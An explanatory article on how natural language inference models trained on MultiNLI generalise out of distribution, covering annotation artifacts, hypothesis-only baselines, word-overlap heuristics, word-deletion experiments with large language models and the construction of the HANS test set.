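# Out-of-distribution generalisation of natural language inference models trained on MultiNLI

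## The inference task, the MultiNLI corpus and two kinds of test

Natural language inference (NLI), or recognising textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A system labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Many systems learn the task from MultiNLI (MNLI), a corpus of about 433,000 labelled pairs of English sentences. These systems label new MNLI pairs accurately but often fail on pairs that researchers have built differently, so it is unclear whether they have learned inference or only regularities of the corpus.

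In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MNLI as a test of language understanding. Translation and dialogue systems have to do more than understand sentences, so their scores mix several abilities. Williams et al. argued that an NLI system has only one hard problem, representing what the two sentences mean. This argument assumes that a system cannot find the right label by an easier route.

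### The three labels

Williams and colleagues define the label as entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, contradiction if the hypothesis must then be false, and neutral if neither holds. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) use the pairs below, which come from MNLI's training set, as illustrations in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Why |
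|---|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | Entailment | Turning back to someone is a way of turning to them. |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | Contradiction | The two sentences cannot both be true of the same people. |
| okay well i live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton. | Neutral | The speaker may own a house there or rent a flat. |

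These relations are looser than those of formal logic. MNLI annotators were told to use their knowledge of the world as well as the premise. Labels also depend on whether the two sentences describe the same event. Williams and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences refer to the same boat, but neutral if they refer to different boats. Because the boundary between these two labels is not sharp, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, merged them into a single label, non-entailment, for their test set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems).

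### How annotators produced the corpus

MNLI's method comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). About 2,500 crowdworkers wrote hypotheses for photo captions, producing 570,152 sentence pairs. Captions describe concrete, visible scenes, so SNLI contains little about time, belief or possibility.

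To cover more of the language, Williams and colleagues took their premises from ten sources of written and spoken American English, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations. A crowdworker saw one premise at a time and wrote three new sentences for it: one definitely correct given the premise, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. The researchers paired each sentence with the premise and labelled the pairs entailment, neutral and contradiction respectively. The three labels are therefore about equally common, and a system that always gives the same answer scores around 35%. In all, 387 people took part.

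Each training pair has only the label its writer intended. For each development and test pair, four more workers also chose a label, and the majority label among the five became the gold label, which is treated as correct. All five labels matched for 58.2% of these pairs. For 1.8%, no label received three votes, and standard evaluations exclude those pairs.

The training set has 392,702 pairs from five of the ten genres. The development and test sets have 20,000 pairs each and cover all ten. Half the pairs in each set are "matched", meaning they come from the training genres, and half are "mismatched", meaning they come from the other five, such as face-to-face conversations and the report of the 9/11 Commission. The mismatched pairs test whether a system works on unfamiliar kinds of text. The strongest of the original baseline systems was almost as accurate on mismatched test pairs (72.1%)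 as on matched ones (72.3%).

Genre is only one of the things that can vary. The same kind of worker wrote every hypothesis in both halves in response to nearly the same request, and that request encourages routine. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) propose in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that workers settled on quick strategies for each label. They made a detail vaguer or dropped it to get an entailed sentence, added a cause or purpose to get a neutral one, and often put in a negation to get a contradiction. In one SNLI premise, a woman who sells bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis mentions "at least three people", the neutral one has the woman earning money for her family, and the contradiction contains the word "not". Such habits leave enough traces for a classifier given only the hypothesis to label more than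 half of MNLI correctly.

Gururangan and colleagues stress that the problem lies in the sample as a whole, which over-represents certain kinds of entailment, neutrality and contradiction. This does not make any individual pair wrong.

They also suspect that the instructions primed the writers. SNLI's guidelines offered "There are animals outdoors" as an example entailment for a caption about two dogs in a field, and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most typical of entailed hypotheses in that corpus. This is only suggestive, because a corpus full of photographs of dogs would contain such words anyway. Better evidence comes from *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020), which describes a variant of the task in which annotators edited an existing sentence. This change largely removed MNLI's strong link between negation and contradiction,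 and no comparable new link appeared.

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) recreated part of SNLI using three large language models (LLMs) in place of crowdworkers. The LLMs used strategies much like the crowdworkers', and classifiers that saw only the hypothesis reached 86 to 96% accuracy on the resulting data. Haste and boredom among human workers are therefore not the whole cause either. The LLMs may have absorbed these habits from human text, including SNLI, but asking anyone to invent a sentence to fit a given label seems to be enough to produce regularities.

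In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania and Chen (2020) compared having crowdworkers write examples with two protocols in which a program proposed sentence pairs and workers only labelled them. Neither protocol produced training data that generalised better, and they concluded that writing was still the best known option.

### From a sentence pair to a label

Most of the work on MNLI's weaknesses concerns encoder models. The standard example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) developed at Google. During pre-training on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, BERT learns to restore hidden words and to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text. Fine-tuning then adapts it to NLI.

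The input for fine-tuning is one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It consists of a special marker, the premise, a separator and the hypothesis, in that order. BERT turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position and which sentence it belongs to. Twelve layers (in the base version) then update each vector using all the others, so words in the premise and hypothesis can affect each other's vectors. The marker's final vector, C, has 768 entries and serves as a summary of the pair.

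A small classifier reads the label off this summary. It is a matrix W with one row of 768 weights for each of the three labels. Multiplying gives three scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

p = softmax(C Wᵀ)

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log p(gold label)

The loss on a pair is about 0.1 if the network gives the gold label a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives it 0.01. The training program averages the loss over a batch of 32 pairs, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next batch. Devlin and colleagues ran through the training data three times. Fine-tuning changes all the weights, both the 110 million from pre-training and the 2,304 that the classifier adds. The base version reached 84.6% accuracy on the matched test set and 83.4% on the mismatched one.

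An LLM needs no added classifier, because it already assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, gave eight LLMs a premise and a hypothesis and asked them to answer in one word whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They used this prompt on its own (zero-shot) and with five training pairs and their answers placed before the question (five-shot). For the models they ran themselves, the prediction is the one of the three answer words with the highest probability.

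Without fine-tuning on MNLI, Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% this way and the much smaller OLMo 3 7B scored 88.8%. The same researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an encoder of BERT's type, on the full training set, and it scored slightly lower, at 87.8%. Scores of prompted models need some care in interpretation, since an LLM may favour one answer word whatever the input. Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 63% of MNLI pairs and scored only 67.2%.

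Researchers can also fine-tune an LLM on the task. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, wrote each pair as a user's request and its label as the reply. They computed the cross-entropy loss only on the reply's tokens, and trained a small set of added weights while keeping the original network fixed. Trained on just 1,000 MNLI pairs, LLaMA 3.1 8B reached 92.0% on matched data. However, they had merged neutral and contradiction, which made the task two-way and easier than the one used to test BERT.

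### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

All the scores so far come from MNLI's own evaluation data. McCoy and colleagues call success on such data in-distribution generalisation, because the examples are new but come from the same distribution as the training set. Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on examples from a different distribution. In practice, the distinction depends on how people produced the data. The mismatched half of MNLI's evaluation data changes the genre of the premises but keeps the procedure for writing hypotheses. It is therefore still an in-distribution test with respect to regularities which that procedure created, and provides little evidence of whether a system depends on them.

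The same model can do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI labels about 84% of unseen MNLI pairs correctly, but given the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer", it may label "The lawyer visited the doctor" as entailed.

The BERT model that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS made this mistake on every pair that swaps subject and object. *UNMASK* (2026) still reports average accuracies below 10% for ordinarily trained BERT models on the pairs that HANS was designed to make difficult. The mistake is not inevitable, since accuracy on the swapped pairs ranged from 0 to 66% when McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times.

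One explanation is that the model relies on a heuristic, or shortcut, which is a decision rule that gives the right label on most training pairs but is not valid inference. An example is the rule "predict entailment if every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise". This rule correctly predicts entailment for the pair about the woman who turned back to him, since "she", "turned", "to" and "him" are all in the premise. It also predicts entailment for the pair about the doctor and the lawyer, whose two sentences consist of exactly the same words. That prediction is wrong, because a doctor may visit a lawyer who never visits the doctor. The rule fails here because it ignores word order, which shows who did what to whom in English.

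That one pair is enough to prove the rule invalid, but how often the rule succeeds depends on the mix of pairs in a dataset. In MNLI's training set, examples that support the rule outnumber those that contradict it by about eight to one, so the rule is right almost nine times in ten where it applies. One contradicting example has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", which reverses the relation using the same words.

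Such pairs make up fewer than one in a thousand of the training set, so they might have little effect on what a network learns. Even if a network follows the rule so firmly that it gives the gold label a probability of only 0.01 on every one of them, a loss of 4.6 each, they add less than 0.005 to the average loss over the whole training set. McCoy and colleagues argue more generally that when a heuristic is usually right, minimising the loss does little to make a model learn anything better. A network could even eliminate the small loss from these pairs and keep the rule, by memorising the exceptions or by learning a second shortcut that happens to cover them.

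An in-distribution test cannot reveal this, because its pairs come in much the same mixture as the training data. A model that reasons from meaning and a model that relies on shortcuts can earn similar scores on it, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that such a benchmark cannot distinguish the two. A test set in which the rule fails on half the pairs would separate them, since the rule alone would score 50%. A low score on such a set is harder to interpret. BERT's answer about the doctor and the lawyer is what the heuristic predicts, but a network that could not distinguish subjects from objects would give the same answer, and a network that had never been trained on sentences of that kind might too.

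## Evidence from the data: the cues that MultiNLI rewards

Whether one sentence follows from another depends on both of them, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should score no better than always guessing the most common label. If it does score better, the hypotheses must contain cues, which are surface properties that predict the label. Two groups ran this test in 2018.

### Labels guessed from the hypothesis alone

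Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order.

| Hypothesis-only classifier | Evaluation data | Accuracy (%) | Commonest label (%) |
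|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | SNLI test | 67.0 | 34.3 |
| fastText | MNLI matched test | 53.9 | 35.4 |
| fastText | MNLI mismatched test | 52.3 | 35.2 |
| Recurrent network | SNLI test | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| Recurrent network | MNLI matched development | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| Recurrent network | MNLI mismatched development | 55.2 | 35.2 |

The recurrent network does only slightly better than fastText, so most of the signal probably comes from the writers' choice of words rather than their order. The result is also stable, since Talman and Chatzikyriakidis got 54.3% on MNLI in 2026 with a logistic regression on single words and word pairs.

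To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training set:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when the word and the label are independent and positive when they occur together more often than chance predicts. Rare words can get high values by accident, so the researchers added 100 to every count before computing PMI. Negation words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong indicators of contradiction. In MNLI, words like "some" and "various" were associated with entailment, and "because" and "popular" with neutral. But each of the five words most typical of contradiction in MNLI occurs in under 8% of contradictory hypotheses, so the classifier has to combine many weak cues.

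Negation is an unusually reliable cue for contradiction in MultiNLI. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes a training split of 206,175 pairs in which only 1,521, less than 1%, are entailments containing one of four negation words. Models with standard training tended to do worst on neutral pairs with negation words, as they would if they had learned to answer "contradiction" when they saw negation.

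A model that sees only the hypothesis can succeed without relying on annotators' habits. Poliak and colleagues tested such a model on ten datasets, and on six of them it did better than always guessing the most common label. One of the six had hypotheses generated automatically from templates, and there the model learned, for example, that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. A system may reasonably use such knowledge about the world, although it makes the premise unnecessary.

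### From an available cue to a cue in use

A hypothesis-only score measures how well the hypotheses in a dataset predict its labels, but it does not show whether a model that reads both sentences uses the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues tried to test this by splitting the test data into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only fastText classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. The best of three full NLI models scored 87.6% on the easy matched MultiNLI pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The drop fits that conclusion but does not establish it, because a pair with a conventional hypothesis may also be easier for a model that reads the premise.

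A more direct test changes the premise but keeps the hypothesis. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) chose SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, then rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, they changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong every time. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI data, got roughly 73% of the 300 edited pairs right. Its accuracy ranged from 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment to 90% when a contradiction did, so the premise clearly influenced its answers but did not always determine them.

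Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea and applied it to MNLI and nine other datasets. They take a pair that the model has labelled entailment or contradiction, replace its premise with a random one from the same data, and check whether the answer changes. It should change to neutral, because the two sentences are now unrelated. In a manual check of 50 re-paired MNLI examples, the old label was wrong every time. How much models relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the data, and some datasets with strong cues produced models that did not depend on them. GPT-3 became less attentive as the number of examples in its prompt grew, even though its test accuracy rose.

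Counts and hypothesis-only scores can therefore show that a cue is available and how much a model could gain from it. Determining whether a particular model uses the cue requires testing that model's behaviour.

### Word overlap and its exceptions

The cues described so far are in the hypothesis alone. Others depend on how the two sentences relate, so a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect them. McCoy and colleagues counted how often three rules based on such cues give the right answer in MNLI's training set. The lexical overlap heuristic, which failed on the example of the doctor and the lawyer, applies whenever all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. The subsequence heuristic also requires those words to form an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the constituent heuristic further requires that stretch to be a complete phrase or clause. Each rule is a special case of the one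 before it, so the counts for lexical overlap include those for the other two.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |

Subtracting the second row from the first leaves 884 supporting and 189 contradicting pairs in which the hypothesis uses the premise's words but not as one unbroken stretch. Word order matters most in these pairs, and the overlap rule is least accurate on them, though it is still right on 82% of them.

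A network can account for 133 of the 261 exceptions by learning a second shortcut, which predicts contradiction whenever only the premise is negated, as when "I don't care" precedes "I care". That leaves only 128 of the 392,702 training pairs, or about one in 3,070, as evidence against the first shortcut. In one, the premise is that top Enron executives were free to exercise their stock options, and the hypothesis is "Top Enron executives were free to exercise." In another, the premise is that a columnist called liberal education reform a failure, and the hypothesis states the failure as fact.

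The loss therefore gives a network little reason to drop the rule. Even following it blindly adds less than 0.005 to the average loss, and a more cautious network loses less. Suppose a network notices complete overlap but cannot tell the supporting pairs from the contradicting ones. It does best by giving entailment a probability of 0.892 on all 2,419 pairs, which is the rate at which the rule is right. If the task is simplified to entailment against non-entailment, the average loss on these pairs is then

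−(0.892 log 0.892 + 0.108 log 0.108) ≈ 0.34

Perfect inference would reduce this to zero. But the pairs make up only 0.6% of the training set, so the average loss over the whole set would fall by only 0.002. If the network already handles the 133 negated cases with its second shortcut, the remaining gain is about 0.0013. By comparison, raising the gold label's probability from 0.5 to 1 on one ordinary pair in a hundred would lower the average loss by 0.007. The exceptions without negation are also rare in training, appearing in at most 128 of the roughly 12,300 batches of 32 pairs in one pass through the data.

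The 2,158 supporting pairs are also only 0.55% of the training set, so learning the exact rule would reduce the loss very little. Networks may be more likely to learn a looser tendency, that entailment is more probable when the sentences share more words, because it would apply to many more pairs. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, looked at MNLI development pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. BERT-base labelled 96.4% of the entailed pairs correctly but only 82.5% of the others, which is consistent with that tendency. The gap was only 3.5 points for the larger RoBERTa-large.

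McCoy and colleagues suspect that exceptions would be scarce in any corpus that crowdworkers write in this way, since they are scarce in MNLI despite its many genres. SNLI is consistent with this. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of its entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones.

### Does every correlation count as an artifact?

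Calling a cue an artifact implies that it should not be there. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, gave the strictest version of this view. They argue that in a language understanding task, any correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. In a "competency problem", as they define it, every feature x taken alone leaves all labels equally likely:

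p(label | x) = 1 / (number of labels)

Their reason is that context can overturn what any word contributes. "Amazing" usually signals praise in a film review, but negation or sarcasm reverses it, so a competent reader does not judge the review from that word alone. They grant that the word is useful for sorting real reviews, but they are concerned with what a dataset must control for to test understanding.

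They also modelled how human bias produces such correlations. Imagine a writer who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source with two labels. Whenever a certain word appears with label 0, the writer discards the example with probability r and draws again. All the examples that combine the word with label 1 survive, but only a share 1 − r of those that combine it with label 0. In the resulting data,

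p(label 1 | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 this is one half, and with r = 0.5 it is already two thirds. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula, so collecting more examples in the same way never removes the bias. It only makes the bias easier to detect. For a word that occurs n times and has the label in a share p̂ of those cases, the test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

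where p₀ is the share expected without bias, one third for NLI. Take a word whose hypotheses are entailed 36% of the time. After 100 occurrences z is about 0.6, which means nothing. After 10,000 it is about 5.7, enough to pass even the strict threshold of about 5 that follows from testing SNLI's 28,000 words at once.

By this standard SNLI is full of artifacts. The test flags even ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which are associated with neutral, and "there" and "near", which are associated with entailment. Gardner and colleagues then checked whether such mild correlations affect a model. They gave one-word inputs to an ALBERT encoder fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it to the 50 least associated. The label's average probability was higher for the first group by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5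 for contradiction. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they admit, and the same word may have less influence inside a sentence.

Several researchers accept the statistics but reject the definition. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, built a small grammar that generates restaurant reviews such as "the pizza turned out to be delicious". In this grammar, "delicious" carries information about the verdict unless plain phrasing is exactly as common in good reviews as negated phrasing is in bad ones. A larger grammar adds more such conditions. Real language almost never meets them all, so nearly every word carries some information about the label even when nobody introduced a bias. Eisenstein proposes also asking whether changing the feature would change the correct label. Replacing "delicious" with "greasy" should change whether the review is favourable, but replacing "pizza"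 with "sushi" should not, so a correlation between pizza and praise is a real hazard. Telling these cases apart requires knowledge of the task, because the counts do not distinguish them.

Joshi and colleagues apply a similar distinction to NLI. They call a feature necessary if changing it would probably change the label, and sufficient if adding it would probably produce the label. Negation and word overlap, both cues in MNLI, are largely necessary but not sufficient. For example, the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis makes the pair neutral. A model therefore has to take overlap into account, but it is a mistake to treat overlap as enough to determine the label.

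This makes overlap hard to test, because a test writer who keeps it fixed and changes the label must introduce something else, such as a passive or an unusual adverb. A model may then fail because of that addition. RoBERTa-large correctly labelled 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailed pairs in MNLI, but only 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to the remedy that the definition implies, which is to balance the data until no feature predicts the label. Balancing single words is not enough. In a toy training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word is perfectly balanced, yet a model can memorise the four phrases and then fail on "not very good". Balancing every combination of words, however, removes all the information a model could learn from.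 Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that default expectations, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, are part of understanding language and worth learning.

The competency criterion stands up fairly well to these objections as a requirement for tests, because tests, unlike natural text, can be artificial. It is less useful for diagnosing MNLI. It puts "to" and "never" in the same category, and a check on single words would miss the overlap heuristics, which concern how two sentences relate.

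### Removing words from the test pairs

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted words that a human reader would need, rather than looking for cues, and measured how much of a system's score remained. They tagged each word with its part of speech and removed, for example, every noun from both sentences. In other versions of the data, they kept only nouns and verbs, shuffled the words or removed the premise. They tested eight LLMs and several fine-tuned encoders on MNLI and on ANLI, a corpus whose annotators tried to write hypotheses that would fool strong models.

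Raw scores are hard to compare across systems and tasks, so they report the share of above-chance performance that a system retains:

R = 100 × (s_perturbed − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s is accuracy on the altered or the intact pairs and c is chance, one third for three labels. Removing the nouns from MNLI lowered RoBERTa-base's accuracy from 87.8% to 72.8%, which gives R = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72. LLMs complicate the measure because damaged input often pushes them towards one answer regardless of the pair. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items without nouns, and its raw accuracy implies an R of only 22. Where the answer scores were available, the researchers therefore subtracted each answer's average score before choosing the highest, which raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R to 49.

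When nouns were removed, every system that answers directly kept 36 to 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14 to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference. OLMo 3 kept 68% on MNLI with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion.

Part of this contrast may have nothing to do with cues. When numerals are deleted, the open-weight LLMs' R stays at 96 to 98 on MNLI but drops to between 65 and 71 on ANLI. ANLI pairs evidently depend more on specific details, so removing any content should lower R more on ANLI. ANLI also contains cues. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a RoBERTa model given only hypotheses still scored 51.0% on the first of ANLI's three rounds, though only 42.6% and 41.5% on the other two.

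Another possible explanation is memorisation. MNLI is old and widely copied, and an LLM that met its pairs during pre-training might recognise them even in damaged form. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways:

- They hid a word and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. When the word did not occur elsewhere in the pair, the model succeeded about as often on ANLI as on MNLI.
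- They measured how probable two models found the rarest tokens of each item. OLMo 3 32B found the first two ANLI rounds the most familiar, probably because their premises come from Wikipedia.
- They searched OLMo's public pre-training data for exact runs of 13 words. Premises turned up for 72% and 71% of items in the first two ANLI rounds and for only 21% of MNLI items.

If exposure to the text protected a score, scores on ANLI should have held up better. The researchers also compared items whose premises they had found with the remaining items, in 80 combinations of model, dataset and alteration. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in seven combinations, with differences in both directions, while chance alone would produce about four. The search was incomplete because it used the data for OLMo 2, not OLMo 3, and could not detect paraphrases. No such data were available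 for the hosted models.

Cues in the hypothesis fit the results better, at least for some models. With nouns removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right than on the rest. The difference was 4.0 points for the smaller OLMo and 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B. With only nouns and verbs left, and so without function words such as "not" and "no", the drop was 2.3 to 4.4 points larger on these pairs than on the rest. This reversal is hard to explain if these pairs are just easier in general. But with nouns removed, GPT-4o lost more on these pairs than on the rest, and Mistral Large 3 showed no reliable difference.

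The strongest evidence comes from 368 new pairs that could not have been in any model's training data, because their premises come from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. For most of them, two LLMs outside the evaluation wrote hypotheses in two styles. The MNLI style followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and the cue-free style avoided known cues such as negation in contradictions. The human checks left 168 MNLI-style pairs, 148 cue-free pairs and 52 pairs from revisions of Wikipedia articles. A classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses labelled 65.5% of the MNLI-style pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone, but only 41.9% of the cue-free pairs. The table gives R for the main comparisons.

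| System | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New MNLI-style, no nouns | New cue-free, no nouns | New MNLI-style, nouns and verbs only | New cue-free, nouns and verbs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
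| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When nouns were removed, all eight LLMs kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs. When only nouns and verbs were left, the order reversed in all seven LLMs tested. Cues carried by function words would produce both results, and memorisation cannot explain either because the text was new.

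Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, retained nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Explicit reasoning may make models rely less on MNLI's cues, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one model tested on 400 items per task. Grok's scores are also raw accuracies, which can understate how much a model retains. Mistral Large 3, also scored on raw answers, has the next smallest gap between the two tasks. On the new pairs, Grok behaved like the other models.

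The human checking has limits too. Fourteen volunteers, none of them native English speakers, labelled the pairs, and most pairs received only one label. Agreement was good on the 32 pairs with several labels (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). The researchers kept only pairs whose labels matched the intended one, which probably made the set easier. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. The direction of the differences is consistent, and it is more reliable than their size.

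A high R does not always point to shortcuts. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, five LLMs kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance when the evidence passages were removed. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the LLMs most likely relied on biology learned in training rather than on cues in the questions. Models that are sensitive to cues can still do without them, since every LLM correctly labelled between 93 and 98% of the intact cue-free pairs.

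## How curated test sets are built

Researchers test whether a model relies on a heuristic by building curated test sets, in which one or more named heuristics do not predict the label. They write new sentence pairs, edit existing ones or select pairs that some model gets wrong. HANS consists entirely of new pairs.

### The construction of HANS

McCoy and colleagues started from the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent heuristics. They expected models to adopt these heuristics because MNLI supports them and because each suits a common way of representing sentences. A model that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words can detect which words two sentences share but not their order. A network that reads word by word may favour unbroken stretches of words, and one that follows a parse tree may favour complete phrases.

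Each heuristic has five templates for pairs that support it and five for pairs that contradict it. A template is a sentence frame with slots for nouns (N), verbs (V), prepositions (P) or adverbs (Adv). The table gives one template of each kind.

| Heuristic | Correct label | Template | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Entailment | The N1 V the N2 and the N3 → The N1 V the N3 | The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors. → The secretaries saw the actors. |
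| Lexical overlap | Non-entailment | The N1 V the N2 → The N2 V the N1 | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. |
| Subsequence | Entailment | The N1 and the N2 V the N3 → The N2 V the N3 | The actor and the professor mentioned the lawyer. → The professor mentioned the lawyer. |
| Subsequence | Non-entailment | The N1 P the N2 V → The N2 V | The managers near the scientist resigned. → The scientist resigned. |
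| Constituent | Entailment | Adv the N V → The N V | Certainly the lawyers resigned. → The lawyers resigned. |
| Constituent | Non-entailment | Adv the N1 V the N2 → The N1 V the N2 | Probably the artists saw the authors. → The artists saw the authors. |

A program might fill the template "The N1 P the N2 V" with "managers", "near", "scientist" and "resigned", giving the premise "The managers near the scientist resigned". The hypothesis, "The scientist resigned", keeps only the last noun phrase and the verb. Its three words appear consecutively in the premise, so the subsequence heuristic predicts entailment. The correct label is non-entailment because the managers are the ones who resigned.

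The constituent heuristic does not apply here, because "the scientist resigned" is not a complete clause of the premise, whose subject is "the managers near the scientist". McCoy and colleagues excluded narrower cases from every category, so no hypothesis in the lexical overlap part is an unbroken stretch of its premise, and none in the subsequence part is a complete phrase or clause of its premise. The program generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 overall, half of them entailments.

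McCoy and colleagues used two controls to limit other explanations for a model's answers. First, they chose a vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject of every verb and a plausible object of every transitive verb. Otherwise, a model given "The student read the book" could reject "The book read the student" simply because books do not read. Second, for templates that depend on which constructions a verb allows, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MNLI's training set. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can recognise this only if it has learned that "believe" can take a whole clause.

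Passive sentences show why McCoy and colleagues merged the neutral and contradiction labels. If a judge helped an actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, so the label could be neutral. But a reader would normally take the premise to imply that the actor did not, so the label could also be contradiction under MNLI's loose definition.

McCoy and colleagues also tested people on the set. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project agreed with 97% of the labels, but 95 crowdworkers agreed with only 76%, even after the researchers excluded 105 others who failed simple control questions. This suggests that the labels are mostly right but that some sentences are hard to read. In "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", for example, a reader may at first think the actors presented the doctors. However, the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed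 pairs (77%), so difficulty alone need not produce the lopsided errors that the heuristics predict.

HANS also differs from MNLI in ways unrelated to how often the heuristics succeed. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) notes that training pairs often have 20 or 30 tokens with only one or two in common, whereas HANS pairs are short and share all but one or two. A model might therefore fail on HANS because the input is unfamiliar. The supporting pairs partly control for this, since they are just as short and share as many words. They control less well for the unfamiliar grammar that Joshi and colleagues warn about, because some constructions, such as clauses joined by "or", occur only in contradicting pairs.

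### Scoring the two halves

A model trained on MNLI chooses among three labels, so its answers must be converted when a test set has only two, entailment and non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues took the most probable label and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. They could instead have added the neutral and contradiction probabilities before comparing them with entailment. If a model gives entailment 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25, the first method yields entailment and the second yields non-entailment, by 0.60 to 0.40. In practice the choice mattered little, because the models nearly always gave one label more than half the probability. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) merges the labels in the same way to score a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on MNLI.

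Let s be accuracy on supporting pairs and c accuracy on contradicting pairs, both in percent. The halves are equally large, so

overall accuracy = (s + c) / 2
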